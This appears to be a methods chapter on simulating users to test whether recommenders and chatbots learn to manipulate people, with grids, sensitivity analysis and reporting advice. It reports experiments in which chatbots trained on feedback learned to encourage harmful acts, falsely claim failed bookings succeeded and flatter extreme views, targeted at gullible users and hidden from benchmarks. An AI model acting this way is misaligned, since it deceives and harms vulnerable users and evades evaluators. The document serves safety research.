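| Nothing | 30% |
| A free cue, four times as common among susceptible users | 9.7% |
| Each user's type, for 0.3 clicks | 8.6% |
| Each user's type, for 0.05 clicks | 1.4% |
| Each user's type, for free | Any share above zero |

These thresholds depend on the assumptions from earlier sections. If the shift in a user's preferences fades by 10% per step, the gain from each susceptible user falls from 3.5 clicks to about 0.36. The threshold rises from 30% to about 81% for a policy that can't tell users apart, and from 1.4% to about 14% for one that uses the test that loses few clicks.

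The last row of the table describes the incentive, but a policy may not learn to follow it. When 2% of users are susceptible, perfect targeting raises the average from 12 clicks per user to 12.07, a gain that a noisy training method could easily fail to detect. The method also needs examples of the full investment succeeding. Random exploration produces the full investment in only about one interaction in 4,000, and one in 50 of those involves a susceptible user, so a success would occur about once in 200,000 interactions.

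### Four settings with a chatbot

Williams and colleagues studied targeting in a setting where learning is much easier, because the chatbot can change its replies gradually and the user rates them immediately. The policy was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot model from Meta.

In each round of training, the chatbot held thousands of conversations. Another language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had written the roughly 130,000 opening situations. A third model rated each reply from 1 to 10 from the user's point of view. Such models were bad at giving occasional thumbs up or down when asked, so the researchers counted the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs down. They then applied Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which makes a model more likely to produce replies marked as good and less likely to produce those marked as bad. Unlike many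 similar methods, KTO doesn't need to compare two replies to the same message. Training continued until the ratings stopped rising.

The researchers first assumed that all users were susceptible, or "gameable" in their terms. The chatbot learned harmful behavior in each of four settings.

| Setting | The user's situation | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Feels tempted by something harmful, such as drugs, gambling or theft | To encourage it and leave out the consequences |
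| Booking | Wants a ticket, room or table, but the booking tool always fails and the user can't see the error | To claim success, ignore the error or talk the user out of booking |
| Advice | Is unsure whether to try something risky for the first time | To omit the risks, which made users much more likely to go ahead |
| Politics | Asks for an opinion in words that reveal their own | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

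Some of this comes directly from how the researchers set up the users. In the advice setting, users who take the risk have a good experience and may give later replies higher ratings. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that both this and a booking tool that never works are unrealistic. They aimed to show that such behavior can emerge, not to estimate how often it does.

The assumption that every user is gameable is easier to defend in the booking setting than in therapy. Booking users cannot see the error message, so a false claim of success could win approval from any of them, at least until the ticket fails to arrive. In therapy, many real people would prefer a difficult truth to encouragement they know is bad for them. The researchers therefore varied the share of gameable users only in the therapy setting.

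They repeated the training in all four settings with Google's Gemma-2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, and harmful behavior again increased significantly. They had tuned the training less carefully for these models and regard the results as a lower limit. An earlier training method, which learned only from the best-rated conversations, gave similar results more slowly and less reliably. Harmful behavior therefore doesn't need one particular model or algorithm to emerge, but all the experiments used simulated users of the same design.

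### Lowering the share to 2%

In the mixed therapy runs, gameable users give a high rating when the chatbot validates a harmful plan. In *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, a talk on the experiments, Carroll explains that the other users prefer replies that are compassionate but set boundaries and encourage growth. The two groups therefore rate the same reply in opposite ways, so the chatbot can get the highest reward only by treating them differently.

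The researchers reduced the gameable share from 100% to as little as 2%. The results for the two groups were:

- *Gameable users.* The chatbot still learned to act harmfully with them, and Williams and colleagues report almost no difference in the amount of harm between shares.
- *Other users.* With the remaining 98%, the chatbot behaved appropriately, or much as it had before training.

The chatbot recognized gameable users from background text. Each therapy conversation began with notes from supposed earlier sessions, listing the user's age, job, problem, history, thought patterns and character traits. The researchers told Claude to imply that gameable users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and that the others were independent and made their own decisions.

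To illustrate the effect, the researchers wrote two profiles of Mateo, a restaurant owner who shouts at his staff and family and wants help to stop. One Mateo is receptive to feedback about his anger, and the other believes the chatbot's advice is infallible. The chatbot from the 2% run praised the first for his courage and offered to explore the causes of his anger, but it told the second that his staff and family were weak and that he should assert his dominance. The profiles differed only in character traits, so the traits must have caused the difference in responses.

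Williams and colleagues suggest that the absolute number of gameable users in the data matters more than their share. A language model can learn about Paris even if only a tiny fraction of its training text mentions the city, and they expect that a model can likewise learn about gameable users even if they make up a tiny fraction of the data.

The finding that 2% is enough may also depend partly on how training selects conversations. If it keeps the best-rated and worst-rated sixteenths of all conversations, each set contains 6.25% of them. Gameable users take part in 2% of conversations, but if their ratings are extreme, they could supply up to 32% of either set. Many of their conversations might be among the worst rated early in training, when the chatbot still gives responsible advice. A method that learned equally from every conversation would give theirs only 2% of the weight. A researcher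 could test the effect of selection by choosing conversations at random from the two groups.

### Removing the statement of gullibility

A profile that describes a user as gullible makes that user very easy to identify. Williams and colleagues shared this concern and tested four other versions of the therapy setting, each with equal numbers of gameable and non-gameable users.

1. *Clear messages.* The chatbot got no profile, but the user's opening message made the type fairly clear. For example, a gameable user might look for reasons to have a cigarette, while another user expresses shame about smoking. The chatbot learned the harmful behavior faster than with profiles.
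2. *Ambiguous messages.* There was again no profile, and the two types of user wrote very similar messages. The chatbot struggled to tell them apart after one message but had no trouble with conversations of two turns.
3. *Identical openings.* The only way to identify users was to talk to them. The chatbot acted harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with others.
4. *Favorite color.* Profiles mentioned no gullibility, but gameable users liked red and the others liked blue. The chatbot learned to target users who liked red, again faster than in the original setting.

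The color test shows that a cue need not be related to vulnerability, as long as the two occur together in the training data. The researchers suggest that explicitly stating that a user is gullible may even slow learning, because a safety-trained chatbot is more careful with such a user and so tries fewer harmful replies.

In all four tests, half the users were gameable, so the tests don't show that weak cues are enough for targeting when gameable users are rare. Suppose the chatbot from the third test talked to 1,000 users, of whom 20 were gameable. At the same rates, it would act harmfully with 15 of them and with 196 other users. This behavior would increase its total reward only if the approval of one gameable user outweighed the displeasure of about 13 others, which is why Williams and colleagues expect the rates to change with the share of gameable users. The successful 2% run used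 the explicit profiles, and running the third test at 2% would show whether targeting still occurs without them.

The second test suggests that longer conversations give a chatbot more opportunity to identify users. The ten-step runs were too unstable to show how much this helps, but the researchers expect manipulation to become more effective as methods for long conversations improve.

### Why standard benchmarks missed it

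Williams and colleagues ran their trained chatbots on three public tests. Two measure sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. The first checks whether a chatbot changes its answers to quiz questions when the user suggests an answer, and the second checks whether it gives more positive feedback on a piece of writing when the user claims to like it. The third measures how often a chatbot completes unfinished sentences with toxic text.

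Williams and colleagues report that the therapy and politics chatbots scored slightly worse on the tests when all the users in training were gameable. The therapy chatbot's scores did not change when it was trained on a mixed population. The chatbot trained in the advice setting became less sycophantic on the tests as its advice grew more harmful.

The targeted behavior appears when a cue is present, and the test questions contain no such cue. Williams and colleagues compare it to a backdoor, a hidden behavior that an attacker trains into a model and triggers with a particular input. Here ordinary feedback produced the trigger without an attacker. Poor generalization doesn't fully explain the scores, because harmful behavior carried over to types of problem left out of training, and sometimes to a different setting.

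In an online discussion of the work, a reader asked whether the tests would reveal the harm if they included the context of a gameable user. A respondent, apparently one of the researchers, guessed that adding the character traits to every question would produce much more sycophantic and toxic answers. This test would be easy to run, but the tester would have to know the cue. An outside auditor who didn't know that red mattered in the color experiment would have little reason to try it.

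Mixing in examples of harmless behavior as safety training during the experiment made the problem harder to see, because the therapy chatbot scored much better on the tests but remained about as harmful to its users.

### Is a realistic minority enough?

Williams and colleagues accept that their simulated feedback doesn't represent users in general. They argue that it only needs to represent a realistic minority. This is a strong reply to the objection that most people are not so gullible, but it depends on three premises.

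The first assumption is that such users exist. They must be vulnerable and also reward the chatbot for harmful replies. The researchers give four reasons to expect this: people like validation, they rate replies before the consequences appear, they can't see everything the chatbot does, and a few may deliberately encourage harmful behavior. The second and third apply to almost everyone at times, so the assumption is plausible. But the simulated users are unusually consistent, because the researchers told the rating model how each type should judge replies. A real person might approve of encouragement to drink one evening and resent it the next, which would reduce the reward for targeting them.

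The second premise is that cues are available. People often tell chatbots about their problems, and some chatbots keep notes between conversations, but a developer can limit what the policy knows. Williams and colleagues point out that a chatbot trained on ratings from paid annotators usually knows nothing about the person who will rate it, so it can exploit a weakness only if doing so raises its average rating across all annotators. In the running example, such a policy faces the 30% threshold, while one that sees user profiles may face a threshold near zero.

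The third premise is that the training data contain enough of these users. At a large company, even a tiny share can mean many conversations, though only some of them receive ratings and the developer may filter out the worst. But when Williams and colleagues used another language model to remove harmful conversations from the therapy data, the chatbot still became harmful. They think it learned from the remaining conversations that slightly more validating replies earned higher ratings, and extended that pattern to harmful replies. If so, the data need only contain people who reward mild validation, who are probably more common than people who reward encouragement to use drugs.

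If all three premises hold, there is an incentive to target the vulnerable minority, however sensible the majority is. The argument doesn't establish how much harm would follow, which depends on what share of real users are vulnerable and how closely they resemble the simulated ones.

### Evidence on the real share

The best recent evidence comes from *Who's in Charge?* (2026), in which Sharma, McCain and colleagues used a privacy-preserving tool to analyze 1.5 million conversations on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot service. They looked for "disempowerment potential", meaning that a conversation could distort the user's beliefs, or that the user handed over moral judgements or personal decisions to the chatbot. They also recorded conditions that might make this more likely, including the user's vulnerability.

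Severe potential for distorted beliefs, the most common severe form of disempowerment potential, appeared in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. About one in 300 showed severe vulnerability. Disempowerment potential was concentrated in topics such as relationships, lifestyle and health, so it would probably be more common than these averages in conversations with a companionship or therapy chatbot.

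These are shares of conversations, and converting them into shares of users requires further assumptions. If vulnerable users have as many conversations as other users but reveal their vulnerability in only one out of ten, one conversation in 300 corresponds to one user in 30. If they have ten times as many conversations and reveal their vulnerability in all of them, the same rate corresponds to about one user in 3,000. The 2% in the chatbot experiment lies between these figures.

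Vulnerability also differs from gameability, because a vulnerable person may dislike a reply that encourages harm. But in a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, Sharma and colleagues found that those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a thumbs up more often than the baseline. This was true for distorted beliefs, moral judgements and personal decisions. A chatbot trained on these ratings could therefore get some reward for such behavior.

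The ratings don't establish that the disempowering replies caused the approval. People who discuss their relationships may rate more generously than people who want help with a spreadsheet, whatever the chatbot replies. A researcher could test this by comparing ratings of different replies to similar messages. Sharma and colleagues did something close to this on artificial messages, using a preference model, which is a program trained to predict which replies people prefer. The model sometimes scored the more disempowering reply higher, even though its developers had trained it to favor helpful, honest and harmless replies. This suggests that the replies themselves can attract reward, at least from a model of human preferences.

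Moderate or severe potential also became more common in the rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues don't know why, but one possibility they mention is that different people were giving feedback. If so, the share of susceptible users can rise in the training data without rising among users overall.

Suppose that one user in 300 is susceptible, with the payoffs of the running example. That share is far below the 30% threshold for a policy that can't tell users apart. Testing each user would be worthwhile only if each test sacrificed less than 0.012 clicks, and a free cue would have to be at least 128 times as common among susceptible users as among others. A profile that describes someone as gullible might be that informative, but a real user's favorite color would not be. At realistic shares, whether targeted manipulation is worthwhile therefore depends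 heavily on how informative the cues are, which the simulations have tested less thoroughly than the share of susceptible users.

### Reporting results by subgroup

An average over all users can make targeted manipulation look negligible. If 2% of users are susceptible and a policy moves all of them and nobody else, the average shift is 2 percentage points, far below a threshold like the 75 points used earlier. Among susceptible users, the shift is 100 points. The report should therefore give the result for each group as well as the assumed share of susceptible users.

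Random sampling may miss the smaller group entirely. If 2% of users are susceptible, a test with 50 randomly chosen users has a 36% chance of including none of them. It is better to test a fixed number from each group, perhaps 200, and then weight the results by each group's share of the population.

Reweighting one policy's results can't replace new training runs, because changing the share of susceptible users in training may change how the policy treats both groups. In the running example without cues, training with 50% susceptible users favors investing in everyone, while training with 2% favors serving everyone. If a researcher measured the harm to each group under the policy trained at 50% and calculated the average for a population with 2%, the result would include harm to susceptible users that a policy trained at 2% would not cause.

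Results for users who are not susceptible are just as necessary. In the test with identical openings, one in five conversations with these users was harmful, and a report limited to gameable users would have omitted this. If a policy invests in every user because more than 30% are susceptible, the rest receive five opposing items with no benefit.

The measure of harm must also mean the same thing in each group. In the therapy experiments, a language model judged whether replies were harmful. For milder problems such as overeating, it counted encouragement as harmful only if it also saw that the user was gullible. Williams and colleagues estimate that without this information the measured harm could not exceed about 85%, even for a chatbot that always encouraged the user. If a judge sees the user's traits, part of any difference between the groups may come from the judge applying a stricter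 standard to one of them. Scoring every reply with and without the traits would show how large that part is.

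## Running many user models together and reporting the result

Varying one assumption at a time can miss the combined effect of several. Suppose 20% of users in the running example are susceptible, their shift is permanent and no cue identifies them to the policy. Investing in everyone then loses clicks over 30 steps but gains them over 100. If a cue does identify the susceptible users, investing gains clicks within 30 steps. To find such combinations, a researcher can run a *sweep*, which tests the same question on an *ensemble of user models* that differ in their assumptions.

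### Planning a sweep

A sweep has seven steps, and the first five come before any training.

1. List the assumptions in the simulated users, the reward and the training.
2. Give each assumption a range and a reason for that range.
3. Include different forms of rule as well as different parameters of the same rule.
4. Fix the measure, the reference policy and the threshold.
5. Choose a design, meaning which combinations of assumptions to test.
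6. Run each combination with several random seeds, the numbers that determine the chance events in a run.
7. Report the result for every combination, including those where nothing happened.

Researchers often neglect the third step. *Sensitivity analysis of agent-based models* (Borgonovo, Pangallo and colleagues, 2022) reviews work on simulations in which many individuals follow set rules, and finds that researchers usually vary only numerical parameters. Borgonovo and colleagues propose treating each alternative rule as one setting of a categorical variable, so that a sweep can combine rules and parameters freely. They tried this on a well-known model of organizations in which problems, solutions and decision makers meet by chance. They varied three rules and seven parameters, and ran each of the 11,664 combinations with 100 seeds. The rule that determines which decisions a problem can be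 part of had more effect on how often problems got solved than any of the parameters. They anticipate the objection that they chose narrow ranges for most of the parameters, which would make the rules look more influential.

A defensible range needs evidence from more than one policy. In *Minimizing Live Experiments in Recommender Systems*, Hsu, Mladenov and colleagues (2024) built simulated users to test how YouTube Music asks new customers about their favorite artists. They explain that a user model trained on records from one policy often can't predict how people will respond to a new one, so they combined records from several policies. Where usable evidence is lacking, as with how quickly an induced preference fades, the researcher should say that the range is a guess.

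A sweep can also include deliberately simple test users, like those of Yao and colleagues, as diagnostic cases, but the researcher should not count them among the plausible models.

### A grid of 54 cells

The running example is small enough to test every combination of four assumptions:

- the shift fades by 0%, 10% or 20% per step;
- the interaction lasts 10, 30 or 100 steps;
- the susceptible share is 2%, 20% or 100%;
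- the policy either has a free cue that identifies every susceptible user, or has no cue.

This gives 3 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 54 combinations, or cells. All clicks count equally, with no discounting. The policy can either serve everyone or invest once at the start, and a policy with a cue invests only in susceptible users.

Let *G* be the number of extra clicks that a susceptible user provides after the shift, and let *s* be the share of users who are susceptible. Investing gives up 1.5 clicks per user, so with a cue it increases total clicks when *G* exceeds 1.5, and without one it does so when *s* × *G* exceeds 1.5.

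| Steps | Fading per step | Extra clicks *G* | Cue, any share | No cue, 2% | No cue, 20% | No cue, 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0% | 1.00 | no | no | no | no |
| 10 | 10% | 0.82 | no | no | no | no |
| 10 | 20% | 0.67 | no | no | no | no |
| 30 | 0% | 5.00 | yes | no | no | yes |
| 30 | 10% | 1.86 | yes | no | no | yes |
| 30 | 20% | 1.00 | no | no | no | no |
| 100 | 0% | 19.00 | yes | no | yes | yes |
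| 100 | 10% | 2.00 | yes | no | no | yes |
| 100 | 20% | 1.00 | no | no | no | no |

Each entry in the "Cue, any share" column stands for three cells, because the share doesn't affect whether investing is worthwhile when the policy has a cue. Investing is worthwhile in 12 cells with a cue and 5 without, or 17 of the 54.

The 31% figure depends on which cells the researcher included, and equally reasonable choices give different fractions, so it should not be read as the probability that manipulation benefits the system.

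| Change to the grid | Cells where investing pays |
|---|---|
| None | 17 of 54 (31%) |
| 50 steps instead of 10 | 26 of 54 (48%) |
| 30% fading instead of no fading | 8 of 54 (15%) |
| Two more update rules: attraction and no effect | 17 of 126 (13%) |

As before, investing is never worthwhile under the two added rules. Attraction adds 54 cells, but the rule with no effect adds only 18, because it produces no shift that could fade. *Sensitivity Analysis of Decision Rules in an Agent-Based Agro-Ecological Model* (2026) describes the same difficulty in farming simulations, where some choices exist only if the farmer has made others. Most standard methods assume that every input can vary independently, which isn't true of such nested choices.

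The original grid also counts some situations twice. When all users are susceptible, a cue provides no information, so the cells with and without a cue are identical. The grid also allows only one investment. If a single opposing item could restore a faded shift, investing would be worthwhile in 18 of the cells with a cue instead of 12. The fraction would be a probability only if every cell were equally likely to describe real users, and nobody has evidence for that.

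### One at a time or all together

The design that takes the least compute starts from a baseline and changes one assumption at a time. Here it covers only eight of the 54 cells: the baseline, two alternatives each for fading, length and share, and one for the cue.

With the original running example as the baseline (no fading, 30 steps, all users susceptible, no cue), investing is worthwhile in four of the eight cells. In the full grid, a 2% susceptible share is enough if there is a cue, but these eight cells could suggest that manipulation requires a large share, because investing fails when the share falls to 20%. Another baseline can be even more misleading. With 20% fading, 10 steps, a 2% share and no cue, investing fails in all eight cells. The null result looks robust because no single change makes investing worthwhile, even though it is worthwhile in almost a third of the full grid.

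Specialists disagree about how useful it is to vary one parameter at a time. *Which Sensitivity Analysis Method Should I Use for My Agent-Based Model?* (Ten Broeke, van Voorn and Ligtenberg, 2016) compares several methods on a simulation of individuals harvesting a renewable resource. It finds that no method gives a complete picture, and recommends starting with an extended version of one-at-a-time variation because it helps to uncover mechanisms. *Variance-based sensitivity analysis* (Lo Piano, Ferretti and colleagues, 2022) calls the one-at-a-time approach a perfunctory test of whether a model's predictions are robust. Both views are reasonable, because understanding a mechanism differs from showing that a verdict holds across a range. *Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* (2026) points out that varying one parameter over its full range reveals thresholds. In the running example, testing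 closely spaced fading rates would show that investing over 30 steps stops being worthwhile at about 13%, whereas the grid shows only that this happens between 10% and 20%.

One-at-a-time variation remains common. *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False* (2017) reviewed sensitivity analyses by field. In economics and finance, eight of the 18 papers used one-at-a-time variation and five used a global method, which varies inputs together across their ranges. In computer science, nine of the 33 papers used one-at-a-time variation and 21 used a global method.

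A full grid shows every interaction between the tested settings, but each added assumption multiplies the number of training runs. With ten seeds per cell, the 54 cells need 540 runs. Adding one assumption with three settings raises this to 1,620, and adding five such assumptions instead raises it to 131,220. A researcher who can't run the full grid can train on a coarse one and add cells near the places where the verdict changes, as long as they decide on the rule for adding cells beforehand.

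### Sobol indices for a yes-or-no verdict

Variance-based methods estimate how much each assumption contributes to the variation in the outcome. Let the verdict *Y* be 1 if investing pays and 0 if it doesn't, and let the assumptions vary independently. The *first-order Sobol index* of an assumption *X*ⱼ is

*S*ⱼ = Var(E[*Y* | *X*ⱼ]) / Var(*Y*).

E[*Y* | *X*ⱼ] is the average verdict when *X*ⱼ has a particular value and everything else varies. Lo Piano and colleagues explain the index as the average fraction by which the variance would fall if the researcher could fix *X*ⱼ. The *total Sobol index* is

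*T*ⱼ = E[Var(*Y* | all assumptions except *X*ⱼ)] / Var(*Y*).

This is the average fraction of the variance that would remain if the researcher knew every assumption except *X*ⱼ. It includes the effect of *X*ⱼ alone and all its interactions with other assumptions, so the gap between the two indices measures those interactions.

The cue's first-order and total indices in the 54-cell grid can be calculated from a few counts. The variance of a yes-or-no verdict is the fraction of yeses times the fraction of noes, or 17/54 × 37/54 = 0.216. Investing is worthwhile in 12 of 27 cells with a cue and 5 of 27 without, so the average verdicts are 0.444 and 0.185. Their variance is 0.017, and dividing it by 0.216 gives a first-order index of 0.08. The total index measures how the verdict varies when the cue is switched on or off and the other three assumptions are held fixed. The verdict changes in seven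 of the 27 combinations of those assumptions, with a variance of 0.25 in each. The average variance across all 27 is therefore 0.065, and dividing it by 0.216 gives a total index of 0.30.

| Assumption | First-order index | Total index |
|---|---|---|
| Fading | 0.23 | 0.52 |
| Length of interaction | 0.23 | 0.52 |
| Susceptible share | 0.04 | 0.23 |
| Cue | 0.08 | 0.30 |

The susceptible share's total index is over five times its first-order index, because the share can determine the verdict when there is no cue. A researcher who looked only at the first-order index might conclude that the share hardly matters and stop varying it. The first-order indices add up to 0.58, so interactions account for the remaining 42% of the variance. As Lo Piano and colleagues note, the two sets of indices don't identify which assumptions interact.

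The indices also depend on the chosen ranges. Replacing 10 steps with 50 lowers the total index for length from 0.52 to 0.05. Interaction length then seems almost irrelevant, although the simulated users haven't changed.

In a larger model, a researcher has to estimate the indices from a sample. The method that Lo Piano and colleagues use for the total index runs *N* random combinations of *k* assumptions, then reruns each combination *k* times, changing a different assumption each time, for a total of *N*(*k* + 1) runs. For a yes-or-no verdict, the numerator of the total index is half the fraction of pairs in which the change flips the verdict. With 1,000 combinations of four assumptions, this takes 5,000 runs, or 50,000 with ten seeds each. *Advances in Surrogate Modeling for Biological Agent-Based Simulations* (2025) cites a study of COVID-19 transmission that needed more than 10,000 simulations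 to analyze between two and four of its 14 parameters. That many training runs may be feasible for a small recommender, but hardly for a chatbot. A common shortcut is to fit a faster approximation, called a surrogate, to fewer runs and analyze that instead. The surrogate may blur a sharp boundary between yes and no, so the researcher should check it with extra runs near the boundary.

Sobol indices suit a yes-or-no verdict when both verdicts are common, the assumptions can vary independently, and the researcher wants to know which assumption to measure next. If the verdict is the same everywhere, its variance is zero and the indices are undefined. If manipulation appears in only a tiny part of the range, almost all pairs of runs have the same verdict. *Variance-based reliability sensitivity with dependent inputs using failure samples* (2023) reports that standard estimates for such yes-or-no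 outcomes often converge too slowly to be practical.

First-order indices alone can be misleading. In a three-input test case from *Density modification based reliability sensitivity analysis* (2012), all the first-order indices for failure were small, while the total indices were fairly high and similar to one another. The inputs had little effect individually but caused failures in combination.

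The researcher also can't learn from the indices which settings lead to manipulation. *Target and Conditional Sensitivity Analysis with Emphasis on Dependence Measures* (2018) discusses another method, the classification tree, which divides the cells with a series of simple questions. In the grid, two questions pick out 24 cells that include every positive result: does the interaction last at least 30 steps, and does the shift fade by at most 10% per step? Among these, investing is worthwhile in all 12 cells with a cue and in five of the 12 without one.

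### How many seeds

The verdicts in the 54-cell grid come from arithmetic, so they have no random error, but a trained policy may manipulate users with one seed and serve them with another. If training produces manipulation in only 10% of runs, ten seeds have a 35% chance of missing it. At a true rate of 25%, the chance is still about 6%. The researcher should therefore report how many runs in each cell produced manipulation, such as four out of ten, rather than a single yes or no.

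Pairing the runs makes better use of each seed. *CoSimRec* (Li, Shao and Lyu, 2026) simulates groups of coordinated accounts that try to make a recommender show certain content to other users. The paper compares each attack with a run that has the same seed, users, items and recommender but no attack. This design would also work if the recommender were the manipulator. The paper uses ten such pairs and checks how often randomly changing the signs of the ten differences would produce an average at least as far from zero as the observed one. The smallest possible *p*-value is 2/2¹⁰, or about 0.002. With five pairs it would be 2/2⁵, or 0.0625, so the test could not reach the usual 5% level, however large the effect.

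A large sweep also produces false positives. If none of 54 cells contained manipulation, independent tests at the 5% level would have a 94% chance of producing at least one. Li and colleagues correct their *p*-values for the number of tests. If a researcher runs many cells and reports only the striking ones, neither the researcher nor readers can make this correction properly.

### Retraining and transfer

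A researcher can change the simulated users before or after training the policy. *Retraining* produces a new policy for each user model, which tests whether the incentive recurs if the training method is good enough to find it. A *transfer* test runs one trained policy in other user models, without further training, to see whether its behavior persists.

The two tests can disagree. Suppose one policy learns from users whose shift is permanent and another from users whose shift fades by 20% per step. Over 30 steps, with all users susceptible, the best plans earn the following expected clicks:

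| Policy trained with | Tested with permanent shift | Tested with 20% fading |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent shift (invests) | 15.5 | 11.5 |
| 20% fading (serves) | 12.0 | 12.0 |

The first policy still shows five opposing items to users whose shift fades, although this now loses half a click. Its manipulative behavior transfers to a model that gives no incentive for it. The second policy does not manipulate users whose shift is permanent, even though doing so would gain 3.5 clicks. A researcher who ran only this transfer test would find no manipulation and might wrongly infer that there was no incentive.

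*Not Every User Says It All* is a recent example of both kinds of test for tool-using agents, which complete tasks such as bookings by operating other software. It measures how often the agents complete their tasks, not manipulation. The researchers trained agents with "strong" simulated users, who state every detail clearly, and with "weak" ones, whose sentences each had a 20% or 40% chance of being removed before reaching the agent. They removed sentences instead of telling the simulated user to be vague because that instruction might also change what the user knows or wants. They then tested each agent with every type of user. The table gives the success rates in percent for the larger of their two models on a set of customer-service tasks.

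| Trained with | No sentences lost | 20% lost | 40% lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sentences lost | 53.9 | 51.0 | 41.2 |
| 20% lost | 45.1 | 39.2 | 40.2 |
| 40% lost | 47.1 | 42.2 | 39.2 |

Moving the agent trained with strong users to the weakest users lowered its success by 12.7 points. An agent trained with the weakest users did another 2 points worse. At least with this training method, most of the loss therefore seems to come from how hard these users are to serve, rather than from a lack of training with them. On the other set of tasks, training with weak users was worthwhile under a different method of assigning credit, so the result of retraining also depends on the algorithm.

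On the other set of tasks, some agents trained with weak users seemed to serve weak users about 3 points better than the agent trained with strong users did. That difference could be noise, because three runs of a single configuration differed by up to 6.1 points. In an exploratory test, agents trained with either a small or a large language model as the user at first did better with their own simulated user, but the order had reversed after twice as much training. Researchers who compare policies across user models should therefore repeat the comparison at more than one stage of training.

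Yao and colleagues' audit of fixed recommenders tests whether results transfer across deliberately extreme users. They gave a large commercial recommender three kinds of simulated user without preferences, who always chose the top item, chose at random or favored items near the top. Each user started from a single random item of average popularity. The recommender's first response was on average 34 to 38 percentile points more popular, whichever choice rule the user followed. After that, popularity declined slightly on average but rose for 31% to 41% of users, so the later trend varied even between users who followed the same rule. To check how the recommender responds to taste, Yao and colleagues then added a preference for or against popular items and varied its strength over ten values. Users ended up closer together in item popularity than they were after the first recommendation.

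### Combining the verdicts

A researcher can summarize the results from an ensemble of user models in a single answer by reporting the worst case, a weighted average, or the range of assumptions about users under which the conclusion holds.

What counts as the worst case depends on the claim. One cell without the incentive refutes a researcher's claim that it exists throughout the grid, and one cell with it refutes a company's claim that its training doesn't reward manipulation for any plausible user. The 54-cell grid contains both kinds of cell, so it contradicts both claims. Worst cases are useful for testing guarantees, but a single implausible cell can determine the result, so the parameter ranges need to be well justified.

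A weighted average can hide where the effect comes from. With equal weights, investing gains an average of 0.41 clicks per user across the 54 cells, although it loses clicks in 37 of them. The gain comes from the six cells with 100 steps and no fading. Without those six, investing loses an average of 0.38 clicks per user. An average is appropriate if the researcher has evidence for the weights, such as measurements of how long interactions last on a particular service. Otherwise, equal weights are a guess that depends on how finely the researcher divided each range.

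It is usually most informative to report the region of assumptions in which investing is worthwhile. With a cue, investing is worthwhile in the tested cells that have at least 30 steps and at most 10% fading. Without a cue, those conditions are enough only if every user is susceptible, or if 20% are and the shift lasts 100 steps without fading. Reporting the region requires no weights, and anyone who later measures one of the assumptions can use it to narrow the result.

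Ekstrand (2021), in *Multiversal Simulacra*, gives a general argument for this approach. Observations of real users are compatible with many different underlying worlds, so he proposes simulating a range of possible worlds in the hope that the real one is among them. Researchers can then plot a *response curve*, which shows how the result changes as an assumption changes, without knowing where a real system lies on it. If the result is stable across plausible assumptions, the exact assumptions matter less. If modest changes alter the result substantially, as raising fading from 10% to 20% does over 30 steps, Ekstrand recommends treating it as highly tentative.

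### When agreement means little

All 54 cells share the assumption that opposing content strengthens a user's attachment to their own side, and that five such items are enough. If real people don't respond this way, all 17 positive results fail. Testing more values of fading would not reduce that risk.

A shared assumption can make it much more likely that all the user models are wrong at once. Suppose ten user models each have a 20% chance of giving the wrong verdict. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is about one in ten million. But if they share an assumption that has a 10% chance of being false, and every verdict is wrong when it is false, the chance is at least one in ten, however many models with that assumption are added.

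CoSimRec makes a shared assumption of this kind. It tests coordinated accounts on news, film and music data, but its simulated users respond according to the same formula in all three. Li and colleagues therefore don't treat the differences between datasets as estimates of how vulnerable real platforms are. For the news data, they also replaced the formula with a click model fitted to real clicks, and the attack's effect on what users saw rose from 8.5 to 10.2 percentage points. The fitted model predicted clicks only moderately well, so this test doesn't validate the result, but it shows that the effect remains after one change to the shared assumption.

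*T-RECS* (Lucherini, Winecoff and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 15 simulation studies of recommenders and other online systems and found that 12 had their own purpose-built software. The studies of filter bubbles, in which a recommender narrows what a person sees, each used their own definition and measures. When two such studies disagree, it is hard to tell whether the cause is the simulated users, the measure or a programming error. Separate software doesn't guarantee different assumptions, however, and two programs can agree because they use the same copied formula for how users choose. *T-RECS* offers common software in which a researcher can replace the choice rule and leave the rest alone. This makes disagreements easier to trace, although an error in the common code would affect everyone who uses it.

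Researchers can find the assumptions their user models share by putting the models in a table, with one row per model and one column per assumption. If a column has the same entry in every row, all the models share that assumption, and the researchers should either vary it or state the finding as conditional on it.

### Training against an ensemble

Training one policy on the whole ensemble is different from using the ensemble to judge policies. A developer might do it to prevent manipulation, but it can make the problem worse.

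Suppose half the simulated users have a permanent shift and the other half have one that fades by 20% per step. The policy can't tell them apart at the start. Over 30 steps, investing in everyone earns an average of 13.5 clicks and serving everyone earns 12, so training favors investing. The policy therefore also manipulates the users whose shifts fade, although training on them alone would not have favored this. If it could identify the two groups, it would learn to invest only in users with permanent shifts, as the chatbots in Williams and colleagues' experiments learned to target gameable users.

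The result also depends on how training combines the models. If the developer rewards the policy for its lowest score across the two groups, investing gets 11.5 and serving gets 12, so the policy serves everyone. This protection is accidental, because if the fading were 10%, investing would earn 12.4 even in the worse group, and the policy would manipulate everyone.

Training agents with varied users may not even improve their ordinary performance. *Not Every User Says It All* tested agents trained with a mixture of strong and weak users, and others whose users gradually weakened during training. Neither method improved success with weak users by more than the variation between runs. On one set of tasks, the smaller of the two models tested also had a success rate 9 to 11 points lower with strong users.

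Once a policy has trained on a user model, a test on that model is no longer independent evidence of safety. The developer should set some models aside before training. These should differ from the training models in their rules, not just their parameters, because a policy trained on 10% and 20% fading will probably pass a test at 15% regardless of how real users behave.

### Reporting the sweep

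The clearest reports separate what the policy did from how the simulated users responded. *CoSimRec* does this with two measures. The main one is the share of ordinary users' recommendation slots that the coordinated content occupies. The other is the content's share of those users' clicks, likes, comments and shares, which the researchers label as conditional on their response model. In their main experiments, the coordinated accounts raised the first measure by 47 percentage points on the music data when the recommender ranked items by popularity, and by almost nothing when it recommended at random.

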